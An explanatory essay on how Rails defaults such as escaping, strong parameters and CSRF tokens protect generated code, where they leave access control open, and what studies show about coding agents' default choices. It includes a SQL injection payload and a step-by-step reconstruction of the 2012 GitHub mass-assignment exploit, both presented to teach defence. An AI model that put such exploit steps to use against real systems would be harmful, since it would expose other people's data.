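# Convention over configuration for AI coding agents: when defaults make generated software safer and when they hide unsafe choices

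## Rails, scaffolding and coding agents

Convention over configuration is a design rule under which a software framework makes routine choices by default and the programmer specifies only the exceptions. Ruby on Rails, the web application toolkit that David Heinemeier Hansson released in July 2004, made the rule famous. For most of its history the rule served human programmers, but the project's home page, *Accelerate your agents with convention over configuration*, now promotes it as a help to AI agents that write software.

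Whether convention over configuration helps with security and reliability depends a good deal on the decision being made by default. There is a harmless standard answer to whether a database table should have a plural name, but none to who may read a patient's appointment.

### What Rails assumes

A web application is a program on a server. When a browser sends it a request, the program reads or changes records in a database and sends back a page. Most of this work is the same for a bookshop as for a hospital, so programmers start from a web framework, which is ready-made code that handles the common parts and lets them add what is specific to their application.

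Rails came out of one such application, a project-management product called Basecamp. Hansson (2004), in *Rails*, presented the first release as the infrastructure behind Basecamp. Days later, in *Rails 0.5.5*, Hansson (2004) reported that a single programmer had launched the product after two months and about 4,000 lines of code. He complained that programmers using other frameworks wrote more lines than that in configuration files, repeating facts that the code already contained.

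Rails replaced most of those files with naming rules. In an online appointment system for a small clinic, the programmer writes a model, the code that represents one kind of record, and names it `Appointment`. Rails then makes several connections that the programmer doesn't have to state. It looks for a database table named `appointments`, sends requests to a controller (the code that decides how to respond) named `AppointmentsController`, and looks for the views, or page templates, in a folder also called `appointments`. It expects each record's number in a column named `id` and a link to a patient's record in a column named `patient_id`.

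Ruby on Rails' *Active Record Basics* explains that if people configure their applications the same way most of the time, that way should be the default. A default applies when nobody states a choice. A clinic whose old database has a table name that doesn't follow the Rails convention can override the default with one line in the model.

Defaults aren't always cautious. According to Hansson's announcement, Rails 0.5.5 showed a detailed debugging screen to every visitor who ran into an error unless the programmer changed a setting before making the application public.

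### One command for the clinic

Rails also ships with generators, which are commands that write code. The best known produces a scaffold: working starter code for one kind of record, which the generator writes from fixed templates. For the clinic, a programmer might type this:

```
bin/rails generate scaffold Appointment patient_name doctor starts_at:datetime reason:text
```

Going by the example in the official command-line guide from Ruby on Rails, that line creates seventeen files and adds an entry to another:

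- a migration, which is a script that creates the `appointments` table
- the model
- a controller with seven actions, an action being the code that answers one type of request
- six HTML templates for the pages people see, and three more that deliver the same records as JSON, a format for other programs to read
- a line in the routes file, which connects web addresses to actions
- three test files, a file of sample records for the tests, and a helper file for code that the pages share

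The command gives no type for `patient_name` or `doctor`, so Rails makes both columns short text, which suits names. If the programmer had also left out the type for `starts_at`, Rails would have stored the appointment time as text too, without a warning.

The programmer then runs the migration and starts the server, and the clinic has pages for listing, adding, changing and deleting appointments. The single line in the routes file, `resources :appointments`, sets up all seven actions, following the pattern in Ruby on Rails' *Rails Routing from the Outside In*:

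| Request from the browser | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GET /appointments | index | lists all appointments |
| GET /appointments/new | new | shows an empty form |
| POST /appointments | create | saves a new appointment |
| GET /appointments/17 | show | displays appointment 17 |
| GET /appointments/17/edit | edit | shows a form for changing it |
| PATCH or PUT /appointments/17 | update | saves the change |
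| DELETE /appointments/17 | destroy | deletes it |

Suppose a receptionist opens `/appointments/17`. The router matches the address to the `show` action and passes it the number 17. The controller uses the model to fetch record 17. The action doesn't specify a template, so Rails picks the one with the same name as the action, fills it in and sends the result to the browser. Ruby on Rails' *Getting Started with Rails* takes beginners through the same sequence with a blog.

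The controller deserves a closer look. Debian's *controller.rb*, a copy of the template from a package in that Linux distribution, contains two database lookups. With the clinic's names filled in, they read:

```ruby
@appointments = Appointment.all
@appointment = Appointment.find(params[:id])
```

The first loads every appointment in the database for the list page. The second loads the appointment whose number is in the web address, and the actions for showing, editing, updating and deleting all rely on it. The template doesn't check who is making the request. Unless the programmer has added a check elsewhere in the application, anyone who changes 17 to 18 in the address bar can read and delete the next patient's appointment.

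Rails offers a login system, but Ruby on Rails' *Rails Generators & Templates* lists it as a separate generator that the programmer has to run. A login only keeps out people without an account, so one patient with an account could still open another patient's appointment until somebody writes a rule to prevent it.

The JSON templates can also expose data that a developer meant to hide. *Rails Scaffold's Dangerous Defaults*, an article about Rails 4.2, describes a scaffold for a record with a name and a secret field. The developer removed the secret field from the HTML pages, but adding `.json` to the address still returned it. Deleting the JSON templates stopped the leak but caused server errors in production, so the developer restricted the route to HTML requests, which worked. Version 4.2 is old, but the current generator still writes JSON templates. A clinic that hid the reason for a visit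 from its web pages would also have to keep it out of the JSON responses.

The generated tests don't solve this problem either. The command-line guide says programmers should modify the test files and add their own cases. The template could not have produced the clinic's most important test, which checks that the application refuses a stranger, because the command doesn't specify who counts as a stranger.

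### Names for what can go wrong

Security specialists have standard names for the failures that matter most in an application like this.

- SQL injection: an attacker types text that the application pastes into a database command, and the database executes it as part of the command (SQL is the language of such commands).
- Cross-site scripting: an attacker saves a script in an ordinary field, such as the reason for a visit, and the browser of whoever opens that page runs it.
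- Cross-site request forgery: a hostile website causes a logged-in user's browser to send the clinic a request, perhaps to delete an appointment, that the user never meant to make.
- Mass assignment: the application copies every field in a submission into the record, so an attacker can set a field that the form never offered, such as one that marks a bill as paid.
- Broken access control: the application lets someone read or change data that they have no right to, as when a patient opens appointment 18.
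- Authentication establishes who a user is, whereas authorization decides what that user may do.

The rule that authorization applies, which says who may see or change which data in a given application, is its access policy.

A template can determine whether generated code is protected against mass assignment. The scaffolded controller in O'Reilly's *Scaffolding*, a chapter from an early book on Rails, passed the whole submission to the new record. The template that Debian distributes accepts only the fields the programmer named in the command. Programmers who run a similar command today therefore get a protection that earlier programmers had to add themselves, but the template still has no access policy.

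### What the Rails Doctrine asks of the programmer

In *The Rails Doctrine*, his statement of the framework's principles, Hansson defends convention over configuration mainly as a way of saving effort. Programmers face thousands of small decisions that somebody needs to make only once, such as whether to call the key column `id` or `postId`. An early Rails motto was that programmers are not "a beautiful and unique snowflake". Conventions also build on each other. Once the name of a table follows from the name of a model, the links between tables can follow as well. Beginners also gain, because there are many conventions they can "just benefit from in ignorance".

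He makes a related argument for choosing a whole set of tools for the programmer. When most people use the same parts in the same ways, they hit the same problems, and everyone benefits from the fixes.

Hansson also warns in the essay that because Rails makes so much so easy, people may come to think "precut templates" can supply every aspect of an application. Most applications worth building have something unique in them, perhaps only 5% or 1% of the whole, and the hard part is knowing when to leave the convention. He thinks most urges to leave it are mistaken, but enough are sound that the programmer has to examine each one carefully.

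Although Hansson is writing about productivity here rather than security, the clinic's access policy fits his description of the unique remainder fairly well. The policy might take up only a few of an application's thousands of lines, and the table-naming conventions that Rails users share would not produce it.

His argument assumes that the programmer learns. Hansson acknowledges that Ruby has dangerous features and says its community relies on nudges and education to keep people from misusing them. Scaffolding ended up with a similar justification. Hansson used it in his famous demonstration of building a blog in fifteen minutes, and for years Rails users disagreed about whether the code it generated belonged in real products. According to Viget's *Rails 3 Generators*, the core team eventually decided that scaffolding should teach people good practice.

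The O'Reilly chapter had already described scaffolding as a head start, not a finished product. It covered an early version in which one line, `scaffold :photo`, created the pages while the application ran, and it listed the hidden code as a drawback for learners. The later generator fixed that problem by writing the code to files. Bigg (2012), in *Scaffold Generator Woes*, still proposed removing the generator from Rails, because newcomers were delighted by the first result and then got lost when they tried to change it. Both sides assumed that users would eventually open the files.

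### From a prompt to a running application

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read a project, edit files and run commands. Simon Willison, in *How coding agents work*, calls the software around the model a harness. The model only produces text. When that text contains a request for a tool, the harness runs the tool and returns the result to the model.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the agent's permissions and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to run. If it replies with a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single request can lead to hundreds of rounds. If the conversation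 grows too long for the model, the harness replaces it with a shorter version.

Suppose the clinic's manager types "build me a site where patients can book appointments". The agent might list the files in an empty folder, create a Rails application, either run the scaffold command or write its own controller, and then run the migration. If a test fails, the error message goes back into the prompt and the model tries to fix the problem. With access to a hosting account, the agent can also put the application on the public internet.

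In Bolin's account, the loop ends only when the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user. An agent may well run tests or review its own controller before then, and a user can instruct it to, but the loop can end without either check.

Programmers who use Codex on their own machines at least have the files in front of them. App-building platforms such as Lovable and Replit offer the same process to people who do not program. The customer describes an application in a chat window and sees a preview as it is built, while the platform supplies the database and hosting. Publishing takes a click or two. The customer can usually look at the code, but the process does not require it, and many customers could not judge the code if they read it. Applications built by prompting, with little or no human reading of the code, are called vibe-coded.

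The clinic's manager would probably test the site by booking an appointment, see it appear in the list, and be satisfied. A programmer who opened the controller might have noticed `Appointment.all` and wondered whose appointments those were. Does a pattern built for programmers who read their code also suit agents whose code may go unread?

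## Which decisions a default can settle safely

If nobody is going to read the code, it matters a good deal what the application does when a step is missing. Security engineers have a rule for this, called fail-safe defaults, which holds that a system should refuse access unless someone has granted it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes it among eight principles for protecting data on shared computers and credits the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

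They argue that the designers of a large system will give some parts of it too little thought, so those parts should deny access by default. If a designer forgets to grant a permission, the mistake soon comes to light because a legitimate user can't get in and complains. Forgetting a prohibition lets everyone in, and the mistake may go unnoticed because people who use the system as intended don't go looking for records they shouldn't see.

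A default is safe if forgetting a step leaves access closed or data protected. The test is to imagine that the programmer leaves out a line, then ask who can read or change what.

Many defaults exist for reasons other than safety. Rails 0.5.5 showed a debugging screen to every visitor by default, which was convenient for programmers but exposed the workings of the application if they forgot to turn it off. Other defaults match what most people do, which is a fine reason to call a column `id` but weak evidence of safety. Willis (2012), in *GitHub incidents spawns Rails security debate*, cites a 2008 article that found four of the five most popular Rails applications vulnerable to mass assignment.

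Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and refusing access can also do harm. Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle*, argues that denying access may no longer be a sufficient rule now that software runs cars and planes. The clinic could have a similar problem if an emergency doctor can't open the record that lists a patient's allergies. For most web pages, though, a wrong refusal does less harm than a wrong disclosure, because the person refused can resolve it with a phone call but the disclosure can't be undone.

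### Decisions with one answer nearly everywhere

A default can safely settle how to guard against cross-site scripting. Almost no application needs a receptionist's browser to run a script that a patient has typed into a form, so framework developers can decide what should happen without knowing anything about the clinic. The page should escape the patient's text, which means replacing characters such as `<` with codes that the browser displays as ordinary characters.

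For years Rails left HTML escaping to the programmer, who had to call the `h` helper on every string. Pivotal Labs' *Prevent Cross-site Scripting Attacks with Rails 2.3.5 and rails_xss* (2009) pointed out that missing a single string could leave the application open to attack. Michael Koziarski of the Rails core team reversed the default in October 2009, in a change quoted in Intertwingly's *XSS Protection by Default in Rails 3.0* (2009).

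*SafeBuffers and Rails 3.0* (Katz, 2010) describes the finished version. Rails marks trusted strings, such as the HTML that its own helpers build. When a page template inserts a value, Rails leaves marked strings unchanged and escapes everything else. The patient's text has no mark, so the receptionist sees odd but harmless characters. A programmer who wants to insert unescaped HTML has to write `html_safe` or `raw` next to the value.

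Escaping doesn't make every use of a user's text safe. *Securing Rails Applications*, the official Ruby on Rails security guide, gives the example of a page that links to whatever homepage address a user has entered. If the address begins with `javascript:`, clicking the link runs the attacker's code.

The guide describes a similar mixture for SQL injection. Methods such as `Appointment.find` automatically clean the value they receive, so an attacker can't slip a database command into it. A programmer can still get around this protection by pasting a visitor's text into a query:

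```ruby
Appointment.where("doctor = '#{params[:doctor]}'")   # unsafe
Appointment.where(doctor: params[:doctor])           # safe
```

A visitor who enters `' OR 1) --` as the doctor's name in the unsafe version gets every appointment in the database. The added condition is always true, and the two dashes turn the rest of the command into a comment. With an ordinary name, both versions return the same list.

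Rails protects against cross-site request forgery by putting a secret token in each form it generates and checking the token when the form is submitted. A hostile website doesn't have the token, so if it forges a request to delete an appointment, Rails raises an error. This check is on by default in new applications.

The check covers every type of request except those meant only for reading, chiefly GET. One of the routing conventions helps, because the scaffold's routes delete an appointment only in response to a DELETE request, which the check covers. The check would miss a cancellation link that a programmer added using GET. Ruby on Rails also leaves the check out of API-only applications, which serve other programs and normally have no browser sessions to protect. A developer who later adds cookie-based logins to one of these would have to remember to add the check too.

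Because the Rails maintainers made this decision for everyone, they can also revise it. Ruby on Rails (2025) announced that new Rails 8.2 applications will check the `Sec-Fetch-Site` header, in which the browser reports where a request came from, instead of the token. Rails 8.2 features were still on unreleased branches in September 2026 (Medeiros, 2026). Programmers who start an application on the new version will get the new check without needing to know about it, but existing applications won't change by default.

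### One extra form field

Rails left mass assignment open by default for longer. Programmers could list the fields that a visitor could set, with `attr_accessible`, or could not set, with `attr_protected`, but neither applied unless they added it. *Hash operations not sufficient to protect data assignment in Active Record* (Koziarski, November 2009) advised developers to use them, preferably `attr_accessible`, but treated the matter as one of best practice, not a vulnerability in Rails. A participant in another Rails discussion, *redesigning mass attribute assignment (activerecord 3.0?)*, wanted to borrow the idea behind automatic escaping and distrust all submitted fields until the programmer marked them as trusted. The participant warned that few developers used `attr_accessible` and that many applications were vulnerable without their owners knowing.

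On March 1, 2012, the developer Egor Homakov raised the problem again. In *Mass Assignment Vulnerability*, Homakov (2012) reported that the few friends he asked didn't write these protections. The next day, Willis recounts, Homakov used the flaw to make a bug report on GitHub appear to come from the year 3012. GitHub, a code-hosting site, was built with Rails and hosts the Rails code. The Rails developer Xavier Noria closed Homakov's original request anyway, replying, "we like attr protection to work the way it is".

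Two days later Homakov gave himself permission to change the Rails source code. Nixey (2012), in *How Homakov hacked GitHub*, reconstructs the attack, partly by guessing what GitHub's controller looked like:

1. Homakov had an ordinary GitHub account with a public key, which is how GitHub recognises a computer that sends it code. The record for each key had a `user_id` field holding the number of the account it belonged to.
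2. GitHub had a form for updating a key. Homakov sent the request that the form would normally send, but added a field that wasn't on it. A vulnerability record in dbugs' *Mojombo* identifies this as the key's user id. Homakov set it to the account number of someone on the Rails team.
3. The controller found Homakov's key and passed the whole submission to a method called `update_attributes`, which changed every field it received, including `user_id`.
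4. The key now belonged to the Rails team member's account, so GitHub accepted code from Homakov's computer as if the team member had sent it. Homakov added a file to Rails to prove the point.

Homakov had to guess the name of the field, but the Rails naming convention made that easy. The convention, which spares programmers from writing configuration, puts a link to a user's record in a column called `user_id`.

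According to GitHub's *Public Key Security Vulnerability and Mitigation*, this happened at 8:49 a.m. Pacific time, and the company released a fix at 9:53. GitHub found that Homakov had compromised three accounts. It suspended Homakov, then concluded that he had no malicious intent, according to its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2012).

People disagreed about whose fault it was. Noria had told Homakov that programmers were responsible for securing their own applications, just as they were for preventing cross-site scripting and making sure that users edit only what belongs to them. But Rails 3 had already largely taken over the job of preventing cross-site scripting by escaping output automatically. Nixey reports that Katz considered mass assignment a matter of authorization, and therefore not the framework's responsibility. Nixey replied that what mattered was the default setting, and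 that Rails was closed by default almost everywhere else. For example, a visitor can't reach a controller action until the programmer creates a route to it.

Nixey's argument seems stronger. GitHub's programmers were among the most experienced Rails users, yet they left out the protection even though it was available. A default affects how often people use a framework correctly, even if the current security guide is right that no framework is more secure than another when used correctly.

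Koziarski changed the default soon after the attack, and a tutorial from Tuts+ dates the stricter setting to Rails 3.2.3. Later that month Hansson, posting as dhh (2012), in *Strong parameters*, introduced a replacement for Rails 4.0, with "some vinegar mixed in for when you forget". Strong parameters moved the list of allowed fields from the model to the controller. In the current syntax, a controller for GitHub's form might contain this:

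```ruby
def update
  @key.update(key_params)
end

def key_params
  params.expect(public_key: [ :title, :key ])
end
```

If Homakov sent the same request to this controller, Rails would leave `user_id` out of the update because it isn't on the list. Saeloun's *Rails Strong Parameters Deep Dive* (2025) describes the same result when the author of a blog post tries to mark it as published. Ruby on Rails' *Strong Parameters* explains that if the programmer forgot the list and passed the raw submission to `update`, Rails would raise an error and save nothing.

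No framework author could have known which fields GitHub's users should be allowed to change, because that depends on the application and, as Hansson noted, can even depend on the user. A clinic might let receptionists change the doctor on an appointment but let patients change only the reason. Rails could still provide a safe default by blocking the save until someone listed the permitted fields.

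The refusal had gaps. In 2014 the software company makandra described one in `create_with`, a database method that accepted a raw submission and set every field in it. The Rails maintainers fixed it in the framework, so application owners could get the fix by upgrading.

### What the clinic's scaffold contains

That history helps explain what the clinic gets from its one-line scaffold command, assuming an ordinary new application with no login system.

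| Threat | Protection in the scaffold | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | Pages escape any string without a trust mark | Somebody adds `html_safe` or `raw`, or a link to an address that a visitor supplies |
| SQL injection | The generated lookups clean the record number | Somebody pastes a visitor's text into a new query |
| Cross-site request forgery | Rails checks requests that create, change or delete records | Somebody adds an action that changes data on a GET request |
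| Mass assignment | The controller accepts only listed fields | The list includes a field that visitors shouldn't set |
| A stranger opening any page | None | Anyone on the internet can read and delete appointments |
| A patient opening another patient's appointment | None | Adding a login doesn't prevent it |

The protection against mass assignment is weaker than it looks, because the generator fills in the list of permitted fields from the command. Debian distributes a test for the Rails 8 template that requires the list to include those fields. If the clinic's programmer had added `paid:boolean` to the command, the scaffold would have let patients mark their own appointments as paid. Strong parameters would have worked as designed, but nobody would have thought about which fields patients should control.

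The missing access policy has a simpler explanation. For the blog in its beginners' tutorial, Ruby on Rails uses the same unchecked lookup as the scaffold, `Article.find(params[:id])`. That is correct for a blog that anyone may read, but not for medical appointments. The security guide calls this kind of lookup "alright for some web applications" and recommends a different one when users may not see every record. For the clinic it would be:

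```ruby
@appointment = current_user.appointments.find(params[:id])
```

This searches only the logged-in user's appointments, so a patient who changes 17 to 18 gets an error. Hansson's example in the announcement of strong parameters also looks up a person through the current account. The scaffold template can't do the same for the clinic, because the command doesn't specify an owner for appointments and a new application has no users yet.

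Even a lookup limited to the user's own appointments works only for patients. A receptionist has no appointments of their own, so they couldn't open any, though someone would report that mistake on the first morning. One clinic might want receptionists to see all appointment times but not the reasons for the visits, while a clinic with two branches might restrict them to the branch where they work. The people who run each clinic have to decide this, and a programmer or an agent has to ask them.

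### What a search can find

A programmer who turns off one of the protections that Rails does supply normally leaves a trace. `html_safe` and `raw` prevent escaping, `permit!` accepts every submitted field, and `skip_forgery_protection` turns off the token check. Each is an explicit exception, meaning a line of code that switches a protection off. A reviewer can list many of them with one command:

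```
grep -rnE "html_safe|permit!|skip_forgery_protection" app
```

The reviewer still has to judge each search result. Katz shows that Rails' own helper for building HTML tags ends with `html_safe`, and Inertia Rails' *CSRF protection* describes `skip_forgery_protection` as a common choice for controllers that receive automated messages from other services. But the search works because the protection is on unless the application contains text that turns it off, and Rails defines what that text looks like.

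The missing ownership check is a silent omission, because it leaves no line of code, error or failed test behind. A reviewer can search for `Appointment.find`, but the same line can also appear in a safe application where earlier code has already checked the user. Searching for the check itself is no easier, since every team names it differently or puts it in a different place. The reviewer has to know who is supposed to read an appointment to see that anything is missing.

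Some mistakes are harder to classify. When a programmer pastes a visitor's text into a query, the mistake is visible in the code, and automatic scanners, including the one that comes with Rails, look for such lines. But the programmer probably didn't mean to switch off a protection, and nothing in the line marks it as doing so.

Sometimes programmers can choose which kind of mistake they will make. Rails lets them run a check before certain actions in a controller, and the security guide recommends listing the actions that should skip a security check, not the ones that need it:

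```ruby
# Checks only the actions on the list
before_action :require_staff, only: [ :edit, :update, :destroy ]

# Checks everything except the actions on the list
before_action :require_staff, except: [ :new, :create ]
```

Suppose somebody later adds an `export` action, which downloads every appointment, without updating this line. With `only`, anyone who can reach the action can download the file. With `except`, the application blocks patients until somebody adds `export` to the list, where the next reviewer can see it. Hearth (2013) makes a similar point in *Strong Parameters As Documentation* about lists of permitted fields, which show anyone reading a controller what data visitors can set.

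### Requiring a login everywhere

Whether to require a login on every page the programmer hasn't made public is a harder decision than escaping, because neither choice suits nearly every application. A newspaper or a shop wants strangers to read most of its pages, and even the clinic wants them to see its opening hours.

Requiring a login is still a safe default. If the clinic's programmer forgets to make the page with the opening hours public, somebody without an account will see a login form and probably tell the clinic. The programmer can then make the page public with a line of code that a search will find later. A default can be wrong for many applications and still be safe if the mistake keeps people out and they notice. A new Rails application doesn't require a login until somebody runs the login generator.

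Programmers may also remove a strict default if it annoys them. Nixey recommended a setting that blocked all mass assignment until the programmer listed the allowed fields, but warned that it would cause frustration and that some features would fail without an error. Saltzer and Schroeder listed as a separate principle that protection has to be easy enough to apply routinely and correctly. A programmer who is tired of adding fields one at a time can write `permit!` to allow them all. That exception would be visible in the code, but its visibility wouldn't make the data any safer.

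A login also leaves authorization open, because it handles only authentication. It wouldn't have stopped Homakov, who had a GitHub account, and the controller in Nixey's reconstruction does check the user before it updates the key.

To cover authorization as well, an application would have to refuse to return appointments until somebody has written a rule about who may see them, much as strong parameters block form fields until somebody permits them. The scaffold doesn't do this, but a database can do it with row-level security, which decides row by row what each user may read or change. Hosted services such as Supabase rely on this feature. Once somebody turns it on for a table, ordinary users get no rows until a policy allows it. Somebody still has to write the policy, and the database will accept one that shows every appointment to everyone. A reviewer could find that policy by searching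 for it, but couldn't search for an ownership check that was never written.

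## How a template generator and a language model choose differently

The scaffold command and a coding agent can each produce a working appointments page from a one-line request. The scaffold command fills in a fixed template, but a language model writes new code each time. Its default is whatever it tends to write when the request leaves a choice open, even if nobody decided on it.

People therefore have to discover an agent's defaults by experiment. Amplifying, a research firm, gives coding agents requests that don't name a tool and records what they use. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) tested Anthropic's agent on four small starter projects: one built with the JavaScript framework Next.js, one built with the Python framework FastAPI, one that ran entirely in the browser, and a command-line tool. The 100 requests covered 20 categories and included "add user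 authentication" and "how do i deploy this?". They ran each request three times with each of three models on every project it suited, resetting the project between runs, and collected 2,430 responses.

### Four ways the defaults differ

With the same version of Rails, the same scaffold command always writes the same code, apart from details such as the date in the migration's file name. Claude Code was less predictable. When Ong and Vikati ran the same request three times with the same model and project, all three runs led to the same main tool 73% of the time overall and 60% of the time for authentication. Rewording a request changed the most common choice in about a quarter of cases.

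The language of a request can also affect a model's choice. In *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked the same questions in English and Chinese, and Claude Sonnet 5's first choice changed in 30% of pairs. It also changed about 21% of the time when they repeated a question, so translation may explain only a modest part of the 30%.

Two runs can also produce different code that gets the same test scores. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (Ong and Vikati, 2026), the two agents each built the same application six times, three times with FastAPI and three times with Next.js. Codex's three FastAPI versions got identical scores on 25 tests of the stated requirements. Two of them used an established library for login tokens, the signed strings that identify a logged-in user to the server, but for the third Codex wrote its own token code. The Next.js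 versions' scores ranged from 56% to 92%. The request allowed only CSV and JSON uploads, but two of Claude's three Next.js versions accepted a Windows program.

A programmer can read the scaffold's template before using it, but no comparable file shows what a model will write. Ong's *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* examined extracted copies of the standing instructions that Anthropic and OpenAI give their coding agents and found no preferred frameworks in them. Claude Code's instructions are to follow the conventions of the existing code, but an empty folder has none. The clinic's manager should probably ask for a plan first, though the plan would cover only that run.

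Rails release notes describe changes to the framework's defaults, but a model's version name doesn't specify what the model will choose. For database access in the Next.js project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the Prisma library in 79% of answers and the newer Drizzle library in the rest, while Claude Opus 4.6 picked Drizzle every time. A team that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have changed its default database library without editing its project.

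The fourth difference is how a wrong default gets corrected. The Rails maintainers corrected the mass assignment default for all new applications with a single change. Anthropic or OpenAI can train a new model or rewrite a model's standing instructions, but this only makes a better choice more likely.

Other people's fixes can also take a while to reach the model. Willison (2025), in *129 posts tagged "claude-code"*, complained that Claude Code kept writing automated test setups with version 4 of a component when version 6 was current. Willison had the agent build a web page that lists the latest versions, and now suggests telling agents to fetch it.

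An agent can avoid much of this by running a generator. In one of the February responses, Claude answered a request for interface components by running `shadcn@latest init`, a setup command that fetches the current release of a component library. Similarly, an agent that runs `rails generate scaffold` gets the Rails template. The unpredictable parts are then whether the agent runs the command and what it changes afterwards.

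### Writing the code instead of installing it

Agents often skip both the generator and the library. In the February study, Ong and Vikati identified a main tool in 2,073 responses, and the agent chose custom code in 252 (12%) of them. Much of this code is a hand-written replacement, meaning code an agent writes itself for something the framework or an established library already provides.

The share of custom code has grown since. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* covers a mid-2026 rerun with Claude Fable 5, using the same four projects and 20 categories. The rerun produced 810 responses and 761 identifiable picks, 163 of them custom code.

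| Model | Custom code, all categories | Authentication | Caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 52% | 0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 11.8% | 50% | 27% |
| Opus 4.6 | 13.7% | 42% | 33% |
| Opus 4.8 | 20.5% | 50% | 46% |
| Fable 5 | 21.4% | 64% | 57% |

The overall rise looks real, since counting all 810 responses, including those without a clear pick, still gives 9.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 20.1% for Fable 5. Amplifying attributes the rise to the newer generation of models, but it ran the three older models in February and the two newer ones in June, so changes to Claude Code may account for some of the difference.

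The authentication figures are less certain. They don't rise steadily before Fable 5, whose 64% comes from 28 of 44 answers. The usual 95% confidence interval for that figure is about 49% to 76%, but the real uncertainty is greater because the answers came from only 15 combinations of wording and project.

The classification also has some error. Claude itself read the February responses and named the main tool in each. Ong and Vikati checked 50 responses it had labelled as custom and found that about 80% clearly were, while the rest were ambiguous.

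Amplifying also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells private versions of these benchmarks to companies that make developer tools, and offers reports to investors. Vendors are more likely to buy such research if they believe that agents now decide which products developers use. That's a reason to be careful with the firm's interpretation, such as its description of custom code as a "deferred sale", but less of a reason to doubt the counts, since the firm published the prompts and raw responses from February.

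Custom code can be secure too. When asked to add feature flags, which turn parts of an application on and off, Fable 5 wrote a system without a library that also checks which plan a customer has paid for. If the plan is missing, the system uses a safe default: it treats the customer as having the free plan, so paid features stay closed. In the security study, Codex scrambled passwords with functions that come with Python and Node.js, while Claude installed a package for the job. Ong and Vikati considered both approaches sound.

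The login tokens gave them more reason for concern. Claude used a library for these in all six of its sessions, but Codex wrote its own token code in two of six. The code worked, but Ong and Vikati found that the signature comparison in the Python version could in theory leak information through its timing, and that the code didn't check which signing method a token specified. If somebody finds a flaw like this in a library, its maintainers can release a fix for everyone who uses it. Only the clinic would maintain its own token code, and the manager may not know that the code exists.

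### An account only a person can open

One recorded answer suggests that an agent might write its own login system because it can't set up an outside service for the user. In the browser-only project, Fable 5 explained that "Supabase needs an account and API keys only you can create". It instead wrote a login that runs in the browser, and arranged the code so that the user could later switch to Supabase by changing one file.

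A coding agent can install a free library by itself, but a hosted service requires someone to sign up, perhaps enter a card number, and hand over the secret keys that identify the account. The agent can avoid those steps by writing a substitute in a few minutes and still finish with something that runs.

Amplifying attributes the missed choice to this, but that can't be the full explanation. The payment service Stripe also needs an account and a secret key, and Fable 5 chose it in all 21 payment answers. The obstacle probably matters most when the agent can easily write a plausible substitute, as it can for a login page but not for a connection to the card networks. A simple test would be to give the agent working Supabase keys at the start and see how often it still writes its own login.

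The substitute can be much weaker than the service. In nine of the 15 authentication answers for the browser-only project, Fable 5 kept the login data in the browser's storage. Visitors can edit that storage, so this kind of login can show different screens to different people but can't protect records on a server. The test project had no server, so it had no shared records to expose. If the clinic's manager asked for a login and got this one, the form would work in a demonstration, and somebody might later connect it to real appointments.

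Fable 5 often left a note about such shortcuts. In 53 of the 163 custom builds, including all 16 caches it wrote, it named a specific product as a future replacement. The effect of these caches on reliability depends on how the application is deployed. A later reviewer can search for notes in the code, but some of the notes were only in the agent's closing summary, which is easy to lose once the manager closes the chat. Amplifying advises developers that a small local implementation is fine for a cache but "worth a second look for auth".

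### Where an agent's defaults come from

The missing Supabase account is one of several influences on what an agent writes. They matter separately because different people can change them.

| Source of the default | Example | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Newer models pick newer database libraries | A new model, or years of new public code |
| The agent's built-in instructions and connections | Claude Code's instructions say to follow existing conventions | A new release from the agent's maker |
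| The repository | The same model picks different hosting for Next.js and Python | The team, by changing the project |
| Written instructions | A line in a project file names the library to use | Anyone who can edit the file |
| Tools and accounts at hand | Without Supabase keys, the agent writes its own login | The user or an administrator, by granting access |

Ong considers training data the strongest influence, because models tend to choose whatever appears most often in it. The evidence is that rewording a request usually doesn't change the choice, and that newer models pick newer tools. But Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of training data from the effects of a company's later tuning of its models or the quality of the tools. The clinic can't change any of these. Ong estimates that a toolmaker who publishes more examples would wait months or years to see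 an effect, whereas a project's instruction file can change an agent's choices within days.

Some influences on the model's choices are built into the agent software around it. *Claude Code's Leak* (Ong and Vikati) counts references to more than 120 companies in Claude Code's source code, which leaked in March 2026. Some of these references let the agent fetch a company's documentation without the user supplying an address. This makes the company's product easier to use, but doesn't prove that the agent favours the company.

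The repository strongly affects which tool an agent chooses. In the Fable 5 study, the most frequently chosen tool varied by project in 13 of the 20 categories. Agents also copy patterns from existing code, which can spread bad decisions as easily as good ones.

The tools available to an agent can determine a choice before the model compares any alternatives. Amplifying found that Dots, an OpenAI agent, defaults to OpenAI's own hosting platform when it builds applications. An organisation can restrict a default like that from outside the model. According to OpenAI's *Creating and using ChatGPT Sites*, Enterprise workspaces can't publish sites to the public until an administrator turns the feature on. This restriction applies whatever the model writes and, unlike a preference learned in training, is a setting that an administrator can look up and change.

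### What happened in a Rails project

None of the four projects in the February and mid-2026 studies used Rails. *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) used five projects, including a Rails 7 application for team collaboration, and gave Codex and Claude Code the same 60 requests. Custom code made up 28% of Codex's picks and 33% of Claude's. These figures can't be compared with the 12% from February, because Amplifying deliberately chose 12 categories in which the best tool was less obvious.

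One category was access control based on roles, such as doctor and receptionist. In the four projects without Rails, both agents chose custom code most often, between 53% and 93% of the time. In the Rails project, Codex chose a library called Pundit 80% of the time and Claude 73%. The pattern was similar for limiting how many requests a visitor can make. Both agents usually chose the library Rack::Attack in the Rails project, and gave a mix of custom code and other tools in the others.

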